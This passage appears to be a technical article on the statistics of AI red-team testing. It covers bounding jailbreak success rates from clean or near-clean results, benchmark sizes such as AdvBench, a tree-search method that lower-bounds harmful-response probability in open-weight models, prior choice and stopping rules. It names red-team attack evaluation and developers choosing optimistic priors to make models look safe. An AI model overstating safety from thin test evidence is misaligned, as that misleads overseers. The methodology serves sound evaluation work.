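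*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to doctors reading claims of zero complications in keyhole surgery, but only for series of more than 30 patients. In *Letters to the Editor* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Richard Browne calculated that 3/n overstates the exact upper bound by 7.8% at n = 20 and by 20% or more below n = 9. He proposed 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which gives 13.8% for 20 attempts.

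Browne's letter also contains an error that a red team could easily repeat. He wrote 0.95 instead of 0.05 in the exact formula, which Robert Winkler corrected in his reply. For 20 clean attempts, the wrong formula gives a bound of 0.26%, which would make the model look about 50 times safer than the data justify.

*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) showed that no popular frequentist method except Clopper-Pearson leads to the rule of three. The Wilson method, for example, gives a one-sided 95% bound of about 2.7/n in large samples.

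### Predicting the attempts after a clean result

The probability that the next attempt succeeds is the posterior mean, which under the flat prior is 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. This is about 4.5% (1/22) after 20 failures, 1% after 100 and 0.2% after 520.

After 20 failed attempts, the predictive probability that the next 20 also fail is 21/22 × 22/23 × … × 40/41 = 21/41. The probability of at least one success in those next 20 is therefore 20/41, or 49%.

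The same calculation for a clean test of any size n gives n/(2n + 1) as the probability that an identical second test will include at least one success. This is always just under one half, so under a flat prior, even after 520 failures, there is an almost even chance of a success in another 520 attempts. A longer clean record does lower the probability of a success in a future run of fixed length. The probability of at least one success in the next 20 attempts is 17% after 100 failures and 4% after 520.

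The rule of three bounds θ at 3/n, but a second test of n attempts can have more than three successes because the count varies around nθ. Tuyl and colleagues therefore call it a mistake to extend the rule to future counts. If θ were exactly 3/n and n were large, the second test would have more than three successes 35% of the time. Averaged over the flat-prior posterior, again for large n, the probability of more than three successes is about one in 16, and the probability of more than four is about one in 32. Three is therefore slightly too low for a 95% limit, and Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for future counts.

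The upper bound can also mislead when used as an input to another calculation. Winkler and colleagues describe what happened when the daughter of one of them tested positive in a newborn screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. The programme had previously tested about 13,000 newborns without a positive result. To find the chance that she was ill, they needed the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000, which puts her chance of having the disorder at about 2%. The posterior mean, with a prior based on expert advice, puts it at about 5%. The higher false-positive estimate, though meant to be cautious, made illness look less likely. A red team that wants the probability of success on the next attempt should likewise use the posterior mean and keep the upper bound for questions about how high θ could be.

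### How often a vulnerable model passes

A developer planning a test can choose a vulnerability rate θ and calculate the probability that a model with that rate would produce a clean result. This probability is again $(1-\theta)^n$, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calls it the false-certification probability. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security company, but its main figures follow from short formulas, and recalculation confirms them.

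| True θ | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 520 attempts | Attempts needed for under 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 59% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% | 29,956 |

Kaur applied the formula to the sizes of eight public evaluation sets, including StrongREJECT, which has 313 harmful requests, and AdvBench, which has 520. If θ is 0.1%, a model has a 73.1% chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT and a 59.4% chance on AdvBench. These figures assume one independent attempt per request; Kaur did not run either set against a model. Reducing the chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight sets, SafetyBench, has 2,100. SafetyBench also consists of multiple-choice questions, not attacks, so it wouldn't measure an attack success rate even if it were large enough.

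Solving the upper-bound formula $1-0.05^{1/n}$ for n gives the number of clean attempts needed to show that θ is below a chosen limit. With 95% confidence, a team needs 299 clean attempts for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. A single success at these sample sizes puts the upper bound above the limit, so a team should expect to need a larger sample unless θ is far below the limit. If θ is 0.05%, half the lower limit, a test of 2,995 attempts would be clean only 22% of the time.

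The 59.4% is the share of tests that come out clean when θ is 0.1%. "False certification" is an unfortunate name for it, because it suggests the probability that a certified model is unsafe. To find the probability that θ is at least 0.1% after a clean test, the analyst needs a prior. With a flat prior, it is $0.999^{521}$, which also rounds to 59.4%. If a developer's experience is instead that one model in ten has a θ of 0.1% and this attack can't break the other nine, the probability that a model is vulnerable after 520 clean attempts is 0.1 × 0.594/(0.1 × 0.594 + 0.9), or about 6%.

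### How far a clean result should move a belief

Kaur also measures a clean result by its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two competing rates. Write $\theta_1$ for a rate that would be unacceptable and $\theta_0$ for a lower, acceptable one. The ratio for a clean result is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-\theta_1}{1-\theta_0}\right)^n .$$

Multiplying the prior odds of $\theta_1$ against $\theta_0$ by this number gives the posterior odds. A ratio near 1 means the test barely changes the odds.

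If $\theta_1$ is 0.1% and $\theta_0$ is 0.05%, 520 clean attempts give a ratio of 0.77. Someone who started at 50% would lower the probability of the unacceptable rate to 44%. If $\theta_1$ is 1% and $\theta_0$ is 0.5%, the same 520 attempts give a ratio of 0.07, which lowers the probability to 7%. AdvBench is therefore large enough to provide good evidence about harms that occur in about 1% of attempts, but not about harms ten times rarer.

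These ratios depend heavily on the acceptable rate. Kaur uses half the unacceptable rate because safety reports often claim a 50% reduction. If the alternative is instead a model that never fails, $\theta_0$ is zero and the ratio becomes $(1-\theta_1)^n$, or 0.59 in the 0.1% case. Wesley Eddings used this comparison in his letter to the editor to explain the Clopper-Pearson bound. At any θ below the bound, a clean result is at least one twentieth as probable as it is at a rate of zero.

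Kaur argues that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single success when the unacceptable rate, $\theta_1$, is above a certain value. For 520 attempts and a 50% reduction, that value is 0.13%. But Kaur acknowledges that when $\theta_1$ is above about 0.27%, a single success also favours the acceptable rate. At $\theta_1$ = 1%, for example, the team should expect about five successes under the unacceptable rate and between two and three under the acceptable one, and a single success is fewer than either. A clean result therefore outweighs a success that favours the unacceptable rate only when $\theta_1$ is between 0.13% and 0.27%, a much narrower range than the claim suggests.

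A developer can choose the likelihood ratio it needs by weighing how bad each possible mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should approve release only if the odds that the model has the unacceptable rate fall to 1 to 100 or lower. If the acceptable rate is again half the unacceptable rate $\theta_1$, this takes 915 clean attempts when $\theta_1$ is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

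### Harms too rare for a feasible test

The required number of attempts grows in proportion to 1/θ, so any limit on the size of the test sets a lowest rate that the test can address. If r is the ratio of the acceptable rate to the unacceptable one, τ is the required likelihood ratio and $N_{\max}$ is the largest feasible number of attempts, the boundary is approximately

$$\theta_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}.$$

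Kaur assumes a limit of 100,000 independent prompts and requires only that a clean result halve the odds (r = 1/2). The boundary is then about $1.4\times10^{-5}$, or one success in 72,000 attempts. For any rarer harm, 100,000 clean attempts wouldn't halve the odds, so Kaur concludes that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good estimates of these rates.

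The limit of 100,000 attempts is an assumption. A developer with a cheap automated attack and judge could run a million attempts and lower the boundary tenfold, if it could find enough different prompts. But tests that need expert attackers or long agent tasks will allow far fewer attempts. At 100 attempts, the same formula gives a boundary of about 1.4%.

Improving the attack can make a clean result more informative than adding attempts does. In another of Kaur's illustrative examples, a full campaign by a skilled attacker succeeds against 90% of models with the weakness and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed prompt set with $\theta_1$ at 0.1% would need about 4,400 clean attempts to match it. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure has a ratio of only 0.67. For a clean result to be convincing,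 the attack must therefore usually fail on acceptable models as well as have a high ASR on weak ones.

The whole campaign counts as one attempt in this calculation, even if the attacker sends 100 messages, because each message depends on the responses to earlier ones. Estimating the 90% figure also requires a positive control, a model known to have the weakness, so the team can check that its attack works. Without one, a clean result may only show that the attack was poor. The judge could also have missed real successes.

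These calculations, including the upper bound of 0.57% from 520 clean attempts, apply only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is unsurprising, since most users aren't attacking the model, and Kaur had no collection of real attacks for comparison. Still, the test would miss a harm that appears only with an untested kind of prompt, even if that harm were common in use.

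### A lower bound without an observed success

After a clean result, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is zero, because a model with θ = 0 would produce that result every time. More sampling raises this bound only if it finds a success. If a harmful response occurs on average once in a million attempts, a team would need about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing it at least once.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes how to show that the rate is above zero without waiting for a success to occur by chance. The method considers one fixed prompt at a time. A language model writes a response token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step. The possible responses therefore form a tree, and multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the exact probability of that response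 under the chosen sampling settings.

Adding the probabilities of every harmful branch would give θ exactly, but the tree is far too large to search completely. The method explores part of it and adds the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. Unexplored branches can only increase the total, so the sum is a guaranteed lower bound on θ and needs no confidence level. The guarantee requires that once the judge flags the beginning of a response, the response stays harmful however it continues. The method can then count the probability of every possible ending without exploring any of them.

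Most branches are harmless, so the search needs guidance. Before it starts, the researchers average the model's internal activations separately over 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, and use the difference between the two averages as a "harmful" direction. The search then favours probable branches whose activations point in that direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful branches and the bound is weaker but still valid.

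In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. At a temperature of 1.0, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, which gave a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of a harmful response. Tree search gave a lower bound of about $4\times10^{-7}$ on that probability. With the larger model Phi-4 and a differently worded prompt, the sampling interval was 0 to 26.4%, which is what about 12 clean responses would give, and the tree search lower bound was about $2\times10^{-14}$. At the lowest temperature, the search found no harmful responses, so its lower bound was also zero.

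These lower bounds are not evidence that a model is safe, because they don't limit how high θ could be. In the Llama experiment, θ could still be anywhere from four in ten million to about 5%, and the upper figure comes from ordinary sampling. The lower bound is useful for proving that a harmful response is possible and for giving the developer an example to train against. Its meaning also depends on the judge's criteria. For a prompt about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the judge flagged any response that named one of three software tools, including Scapy, a general networking package.

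The method requires much more access than a normal red-team test. It uses the model's token probabilities and internal activations, and it needs a judge that can assess unfinished responses. The researchers used models with open weights, and a developer could run the method on its own model. An outside team that can only send prompts and read the replies can't run it, so its lower bound stays at zero after a clean result.

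## One success in 20 attempts under five priors

A developer sometimes needs a yes-or-no answer, such as whether θ is below 10%, more than an interval. With few attempts, the answer can depend almost entirely on the prior. In this illustrative test, one of 20 independent attempts succeeds, and five analysts each start from a different prior.

| Prior | Prior mean | Prior sample size | Prior probability that θ < 10% | Posterior | Posterior mean | Posterior probability that θ < 10% |
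|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(5, 5) | 50% | 10 | 0.1% | Beta(6, 24) | 20% | 6% |
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 50% | 2 | 10% | Beta(2, 20) | 9.1% | 64% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 50% | 1 | 20% | Beta(1.5, 19.5) | 7.1% | 76% |
| Beta(0, 0), Haldane | undefined | 0 | undefined | Beta(1, 19) | 5.0% | 86% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 20 | 86% | Beta(2, 38) | 5.0% | 91% |

The first analyst is almost sure that θ is above 10%, while the last is fairly sure that it is below 10%. Both calculated correctly from the same result, so they disagree only because they started with different priors.

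### Computing the probabilities

The identity behind the Clopper-Pearson limits also gives these probabilities. For whole numbers A and B, the probability that a Beta(A, B) variable is below x equals the probability of at least A successes in A + B − 1 attempts at rate x.

The flat prior leads to Beta(2, 20), so the analyst needs the probability of at least two successes in 21 attempts at a rate of 10%. Subtracting the probabilities of no successes and of exactly one gives

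$$\Pr(\theta<0.1)=1-0.9^{21}-21(0.1)(0.9^{20})=1-0.1094-0.2553=0.635.$$

For Beta(5, 5) the posterior is Beta(6, 24), which calls for at least six successes in 29 attempts:

$$\Pr(\theta<0.1)=1-\sum_{j=0}^{5}\binom{29}{j}\,0.1^{j}\,0.9^{29-j}=1-0.936=0.064.$$

The Haldane calculation is the shortest because, for Beta(1, 19), it is just the probability of at least one success in 19 attempts at a 10% success rate, which is $1-0.9^{19}$, or 86%. The Jeffreys posterior has half-integer parameters, so its 76% comes from a spreadsheet's Beta function.

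### Why the answers differ so much

A Beta(5, 5) prior has a mean of 50% and counts as much as ten attempts, five of them successes. Adding these to the one success in 20 real attempts gives six successes in 30, so the posterior mean is 20%. The real data multiply the odds that θ is below 10% by about 76, but those odds started at less than one in a thousand, so θ is still probably above 10%.

Beta(1, 19) has twice the weight of Beta(5, 5), but its mean of 5% matches the observed rate, so the test hardly changes it. Before the first attempt, it already gave an 86% probability that θ was below 10%. Most of the final 91% therefore comes from the analyst's prior. This prior is identical to the Haldane posterior in the row above, so using it is equivalent to counting an imaginary earlier test with the same result.

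The other three priors have almost no weight, yet their answers still range from 64% to 86%. One imaginary success doubles the number of successes from one to two, while one imaginary failure only raises the number of failures from 19 to 20. Adding just the imaginary success lowers the Haldane answer from 86% to 61%, and adding just the imaginary failure raises it to 88%. The flat prior adds both, which gives 64%. So for low rates, a matters much more than b, and a prior with a small sample size can still change the answer considerably.

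### Three priors for an analyst who claims to know nothing

Whether a prior is flat depends on the scale used to describe the rate, so a flat prior on θ isn't neutral on every scale. Another common scale is the log-odds, φ = ln(θ/(1 − θ)). If θ has a flat prior, φ has the density $e^{\varphi}/(1+e^{\varphi})^2$, which peaks at φ = 0, where θ is 50%. The ranges from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 10% are about equally wide in log-odds, but the flat prior gives the second range ten times as much probability.

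A red team might instead care about the probability q that an attacker succeeds at least once in ten attempts. Since $q=1-(1-\theta)^{10}$, a flat prior on θ is not flat on q and implies a 79% probability that q is above 90%. A flat prior on q is equivalent to a Beta(1, 10) prior on θ. After one success in 20 attempts, the Beta(1, 10) prior gives an 82% probability that θ is below 10%, compared with 64% for the flat prior on θ.

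The Jeffreys prior solves this problem because its rule gives the same result on every scale. The rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how much the analyst can learn about the parameter from one attempt. Here $I(\theta)=1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, so the density is proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$, which is Beta(0.5, 0.5). On the log-odds scale, $\varphi=\log(\theta/(1-\theta))$, the information becomes $I(\theta)(d\theta/d\varphi)^2$. Its square root is $\sqrt{I(\theta)}\,|d\theta/d\varphi|$, and the change-of-variable formula multiplies a density by the same factor, $|d\theta/d\varphi|$. Two analysts who apply the rule on different scales therefore reach the same posterior from the same data.

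The Jeffreys prior has the drawback that it puts more weight on extreme rates. It gives a 6% probability to rates below 1% and another 6% to rates above 99%, while the flat prior gives 1% to each. Whether that is reasonable depends on what θ describes. Kher and colleagues chose Beta(0.5, 0.5) for each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench because they weakly expected the model to refuse a given request almost always or almost never. That argument is much weaker for an average rate over many requests.

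The Haldane prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, is flat on the log-odds scale. It adds nothing to the counts, so its posterior mean is exactly k/n. Its density, proportional to $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, integrates to infinity, so the prior is improper, meaning it isn't a real probability distribution. The posterior is proper only if the test has at least one success and one failure. If every attempt fails, the posterior density is proportional to $\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{n-1}$, which still has an infinite integral near zero. The same thing happens near one if every attempt succeeds. Switching to a proper prior close to Haldane's doesn't help, because under Beta(0.001, 0.001) a single failed attempt gives a probability of more than 99% that θ is below 1%.

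### Ten successes in 200 attempts

More data reduce the disagreement among the priors. If the team makes 200 attempts and ten succeed, the observed rate is still 5%, but the posterior means under Beta(5, 5), Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1, 19) are 7.1%, 5.4% and 5.0%. The probabilities that θ is below 10% are 94%, 99.2% and 99.7%, up from 6%, 64% and 91% after 20 attempts. Each prior still adds the same number of imaginary attempts, but these are now a small share of the total, such as ten of 210 for Beta(5, 5).

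The number of attempts needed depends on the quantity being estimated. Kher and colleagues reran their analysis with five symmetric priors, from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1). For JailbreakBench, they estimated how many of the 100 requests the model refuses more than 95% of the time (θ below 5%). The average error of this estimate differed between the best and worst priors by about 65 requests with two attempts per request, and still by about 60 with five.

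After two failed attempts at a request, the probability that θ is below 5% is 14% under Beta(1, 1) and 82% under Beta(0.1, 0.1). If the model refuses nearly all of the 100 requests both times, an analyst using the first prior expects about 14 requests to meet the 5% standard, and an analyst using the second expects about 82. The total of 200 attempts doesn't resolve this disagreement because each request has its own θ and only two attempts to estimate it.

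Bowyer and colleagues found that credible intervals were too wide in small samples when the prior was mismatched to the true rates. They kept the flat prior for the analysis but drew θ from Beta(10, 10), Beta(100, 20) or Beta(20, 100), which have means of 50%, 83% and 17%. The intervals improved fairly quickly with more data. The results were much the same when they fixed θ at 50%, 80% or 95% and simulated 3,000 datasets for each value. The intervals were too wide because the true rates fell in a narrow range and the flat prior did not reflect this.

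These results are reassuring about vague priors, but they don't test a confident prior concentrated around the wrong rate. If θ is 20%, the 95% credible interval from a Beta(1, 19) prior and 20 attempts contains it in only 79% of tests, compared with about 96% for a flat prior. Almost all the Beta(1, 19) misses come from tests with two or fewer successes, in which the whole interval lies below 20% and the model looks safer than it is.

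### Discounting counts from an earlier model

A developer often does have relevant evidence, such as a test of the previous model version with the same attack. Adding the old counts to the new ones treats the two versions as identical, and ignoring them wastes information. The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, is a compromise. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by an initial prior. For a Beta(a, b) initial prior and $k_0$ successes in $n_0$ old attempts, this multiplies the old counts by w:

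$$\mathrm{Beta}\big(a+wk_0,\; b+w(n_0-k_0)\big).$$

Suppose five of 100 attempts succeeded against the previous version, and one of 20 succeeds against the new one. Starting from a flat prior, the probability that the new θ is below 10% is 64% if w = 0, 79% if w = 0.2 and 96% if w = 1. The choice of w can therefore change the conclusion. Beta(1, 19) is a power prior for these old data, with w = 0.2 and the Haldane prior as the starting point.

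Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the best w. "Best" here means giving the new results the highest probability on average, measured on a log scale. Write θ₀ for the old rate and θ for the new one. The difference between them, D, is the average log-likelihood ratio per old attempt:

$$D=\theta_0\ln\frac{\theta_0}{\theta}+(1-\theta_0)\ln\frac{1-\theta_0}{1-\theta}, \qquad w^*=\frac{1}{1+2n_0D}.$$

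If the rates are equal, D is zero and the old data should count in full. If they differ, the number of old attempts to borrow, $w^*n_0$, is at most 1/(2D). For a rate that has risen from 5% to 10%, this cap is about 30 attempts, so 100 old attempts count as 23 and 10,000 count as fewer than 30. If the rate has risen to 20%, the cap is about five.

The formula can't be used mechanically because it needs the new θ, which the team is trying to estimate. Its simplest derivation also assumes that the new sample is much larger than the borrowed one, and 20 attempts are too few for that. The formula still gives a rough idea of how large w should be, and a developer with several past versions can see how much θ usually changes between them. The choice of w needn't be exact, because using twice the optimal value lowers the probability given to the new results by only about 14%. Reznik also shows that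 discounting all the old data predicts better than keeping a subset at full weight.

Another option is to treat w as unknown and learn it from the data. Pawel, Aust and Held (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, show for normal data, and approximately for binomial data, that the posterior for w can concentrate at zero when the two datasets conflict but never concentrates at one when they agree. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, prove a similar result for a wider class of models and propose choosing a prior on w that encourages borrowing when the datasets agree. Reznik argues that the fall to zero is correct, since w must shrink as $n_0$ grows to keep the borrowed amount below its cap, but that the failure to reach one is a real loss. Neither result helps much with one success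 in 20, because so few attempts carry little information about w. Showing the answer for two or three fixed values of w is clearer.

Old evidence can also come from several sources, such as tests of the previous version and tests of a similar attack on the current one. The R package *hdbayes* (2025) lets the analyst discount each dataset by a different amount. A test that used a different judge or prompt set deserves little weight because it measured a different θ. A test run before the developer trained the model to resist that attack also deserves little weight.

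### Mixture priors and checks for conflict

A discount chosen in advance can be too generous. A mixture prior guards against this by adding a component, often a flat one, with much more probability at high rates. For example, an analyst could give 80% of the weight to Beta(1, 19) and 20% to the flat Beta(1, 1). At θ = 40%, the density of Beta(1, 19) is 0.002, compared with 1 for the flat component, so the flat component dominates if the true rate is high.

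To update a mixture, the analyst updates each component as usual, multiplies its weight by the Beta-Binomial predictive probability of the observed count under that component, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. For one success in 20, this probability is 25.6% under Beta(1, 19) and 4.8% under the flat prior. The flat component's weight therefore falls from 20% to about 4%, and the posterior probability that θ is below 10% is 90%, almost the same as under Beta(1, 19) alone.

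Now suppose eight of the 20 attempts succeed. The predictive probability of this result is 0.13% under Beta(1, 19) and 4.8% under the flat component, so the flat component's weight rises to 90%. The posterior mean is 39%, close to the observed 40%. Beta(1, 19) alone would give 22.5%, which neither the old evidence nor the new test supports.

The predictive distribution can also show whether the prior conflicts with the data. The analyst uses it to compute the probability, under the prior, of a count at least as extreme as the one observed. Beta(1, 19) gives five or more successes in 20 a probability of 2.7%, so five successes would be a warning sign. Of the five priors in the opening table, only Beta(5, 5) conflicts with the data. It gives one or fewer successes a probability of only 0.5%, so its answer of 6% deserves little trust unless the analyst has strong reasons for the prior.

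Passing the check is weak evidence that the prior is right. If θ has tripled from 5% to 15%, a test of 20 attempts will produce five or more successes only 17% of the time, so a Beta(1, 19) prior would still pass the check in the other 83% of tests.

### A prior that favours the developer

A developer who wants to release a model can choose a prior that makes it look safe, which is partly why Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors. They accept that an informative prior can give narrower intervals, but warn that the choice may be arbitrary and bias the result. They add that the knowledge needed to choose well is usually unavailable or unreliable.

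Fixing the prior in writing before the first attempt prevents the developer from adjusting it to fit the result, but the developer can still choose an optimistic one. The report can therefore show a sceptical prior beside the developer's, such as Beta(2, 8), which has a mean of 20% and the weight of ten attempts. After one success in 20, the sceptical prior gives a 57% probability that θ is below 10%, so the developer's 91% depends on its optimistic prior. After ten successes in 200, the sceptical prior gives 99%, so even someone who distrusts the developer can accept that θ is below 10%.

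The analyst can also find the prior at which the decision changes. Suppose the developer will release the model only if the probability that θ is below 10% is at least 90%. Among priors of the form Beta(1, b), one success in 20 meets this standard only when b is 18 or more. The flat prior has b = 1, so the developer must justify a prior equivalent to the flat one plus 17 failed attempts. The developer could instead keep the flat prior and run 17 more attempts, which would meet the standard if they all failed.

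### The worst case over a set of priors

An analyst can compute the answer for every prior in a set instead of defending a single prior. If a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1, the probability that θ is below 10% after one success in 20 lies between 61% and 88%. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, distinguish two uses of such a range. Robust Bayesian analysis uses its width to show how much the prior matters, while conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses only the worst value, to check whether even that is acceptable.

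Engineers developed CBI for safety-critical software, such as nuclear protection systems, where tests rarely produce a failure. Bishop and colleagues published an early version in 2011. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues extended the method to tests with some failures. They argue that a complete prior usually contains assumptions nobody can justify, and that these assumptions matter most when failures are few. An assessor can more easily defend a partial statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some limit.

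Their theorem finds the least favourable prior consistent with such a statement. Let c be the prior confidence that θ is at most ε, let $p_l$ be a rate below which θ cannot fall, and let p, which is above ε, be the limit the developer wants to claim. Any prior that fits these conditions gives the same answer as some prior with just three possible rates: one up to ε, one between ε and p, and one above p. The middle rate can only help the claim, so the worst case gives it no probability. That leaves probability c on a rate $x_1$ between $p_l$ and ε, and 1 − c on a rate $x_2$ above p. The smallest possible posterior probability that θ is at most p is then

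$$\frac{c\,x_1^{k}(1-x_1)^{n-k}}{c\,x_1^{k}(1-x_1)^{n-k}+(1-c)\,x_2^{k}(1-x_2)^{n-k}},$$

with $x_1$ chosen to make the data as improbable as possible and $x_2$ to make them as probable as possible.

Suppose the developer is 80% confident that θ is at most 5%, is sure it is at least 0.1%, and wants to claim it is at most 10%. After 20 failed attempts, the worst case puts $x_1$ at 5% and $x_2$ just above 10%, and the claim has a probability of at least 92%. After one success in 20, the worst case moves $x_1$ to 0.1%, because a nearly invulnerable model would rarely produce any success, and the lower bound on the claim's probability falls to 23%.

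That figure depends heavily on the lower limit. If the developer is sure that θ is at least 1%, the guaranteed probability after one success is 71%. A developer who allows that the model may be nearly perfect therefore gets a weaker guarantee after an attack succeeds. This awkward result follows from knowing so little about how far below 5% the rate might be.

Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast for self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car's fatality rate is no worse than a human driver's, a standard frequentist analysis requires 275 million miles without a fatality. CBI requires only 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human, but 476 million with 10% prior confidence. For a stricter claim after one fatality, CBI requires 3.9 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under a flat prior.

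Salako and Muhammad show how much a flat prior's conclusion depends on its smooth shape. They divided the range of possible failure rates into three intervals and kept only the probability that the flat prior gives to each. To reach about 99% confidence that software would handle its next 46 tasks without failing, the flat prior required 4,602 failure-free tasks. One version of the three-interval analysis, using conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), required 46,861, about ten times as many.

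In CBI, the least favourable prior depends on the claim, so a prior that is conservative for a bound on θ may not be conservative for a prediction about future attempts. The developer must still justify its partial beliefs, and an inflated confidence c makes the result look too good, just as an optimistic Beta prior would. The calculations above also assume independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies CBI without that assumption, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can greatly change the conservative answer.

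## Testing that stops at the first success

A red team that only needs proof of a weakness will often stop as soon as an attack works. For example, a tester might fail 11 times, succeed on attempt 12 and stop. If a second tester plans exactly 12 attempts and gets the same outcomes in the same order, a frequentist analysis still gives different results for the two testers.

| | 12 attempts planned | Stop at first success |
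|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | $12\,\theta(1-\theta)^{11}$ | $\theta(1-\theta)^{11}$ |
| One-sided 95% upper confidence bound | 33.9% | 23.8% |
| p-value against θ = 30% | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| Posterior from a Beta(1, 1) prior | Beta(2, 12) | Beta(2, 12) |
| 95% upper bound from that posterior | 31.6% | 31.6% |

### Why the posterior is the same

With 12 planned attempts, the single success could have come on any of them, so the binomial formula has a factor of 12. A tester who stops at the first success can only get it on the last attempt, so that formula has no such factor. The factor doesn't depend on θ, so it cancels in Bayes' rule and both testers get the same posterior, Beta(2, 12).

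The same argument covers more complicated stopping rules. Each decision to continue or stop multiplies the likelihood by a probability, and this factor cancels out of the posterior if it depends only on the results so far and on things unrelated to θ, such as the budget. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) calls such rules "non-informative". An informative rule changes the posterior, as *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) points out. For example, if the tester stops because a colleague has privately reported that the attack never works, the decision to stop is evidence about θ.

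The prior must also be the same under both plans, but the Jeffreys prior differs between them. It is calculated from the information expected from the whole test, which depends on when testing stops. For a fixed number of attempts, it is Beta(0.5, 0.5). For stopping at the first success, the expected number of attempts is 1/θ, which changes the prior to the improper Beta(0, 0.5). The upper bound is then 28.3% under the first plan and 22.9% under the second. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) take this dependence as a sign that the Jeffreys prior doesn't express anyone's real beliefs about θ.

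### Why the confidence bound changes

A p-value is the probability, under an assumed θ, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Here "extreme" means suggesting a low θ. With 12 planned attempts, the results that count are no successes and one success:

$$0.7^{12}+12(0.3)(0.7^{11})=8.5\%.$$

A tester who stops at the first success always gets exactly one, so the only evidence for a low θ is a long run of failures before it. If θ is 30%, the first success comes on attempt 12 or later with probability $0.7^{11}$, or 2.0%, because the first 11 attempts must all fail. Setting $(1-\theta)^{11}$ to 5% gives an upper bound of 23.8% on θ, the same as for 11 attempts with no successes.

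Both testers get the same one-sided 95% lower confidence bound, 0.43%, because "at least one success in 12 attempts" and "a first success by attempt 12" are the same event.

Stopping at the first success also makes the raw rate too high on average. The raw rate is then one divided by the number of attempts, and if θ is 10%, it averages 26%, because a success on the first attempt counts as 100%.

### The dispute over the likelihood principle

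Under the likelihood principle, all the evidence in the data about θ is in the likelihood function, and constant factors don't matter. A Bayesian analysis with a fixed prior satisfies this principle. Confidence intervals and p-values don't, since they also depend on results that could have happened but didn't.

Suppose the two testers had worked together and produced a single log, but had different private plans for when to stop. A frequentist would need to know which plan was in force before computing a bound, although neither plan affected the model's responses. Supporters of the principle find this absurd. Even L. J. Savage, a prominent early Bayesian, first thought the principle "so patently wrong", though he later could hardly believe that anyone resisted an idea "so patently right" (quoted in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, 2018).

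In practice, an experimenter can cheat by adding data and recomputing an ordinary p-value until it reaches 5%, which will eventually happen even if the hypothesis under test is true. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) argues that nobody can mislead a Bayesian this way, because a stopping rule that makes certain data more likely does so equally under every hypothesis. *Statistical significance and its critics* replies that the error probability is still high and the posterior simply omits it.

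Suppose a developer starts from a flat prior, checks after every attempt, and releases the model once the posterior probability that θ is below 10% reaches 95%. The developer releases it after 28 failed attempts in a row, or after 45 attempts with one success, 60 with two, 75 with three or 88 with four. If θ is exactly 10%, a developer who checked only once, after 28 attempts, would release the model 5% of the time. With a check after every attempt, the chance of release within 88 attempts rises to 12%.

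The Bayesian can answer that at most 5% of the models released under this rule have a θ of 10% or more. This is true if the tested models' rates follow the flat prior. *Do we need to adjust for interim analyses*, a paper on clinical trials, accepts that the posterior needs no correction for repeated checks, but also that a decision rule based on it may need one to control false positives.

### Lost coverage at particular rates

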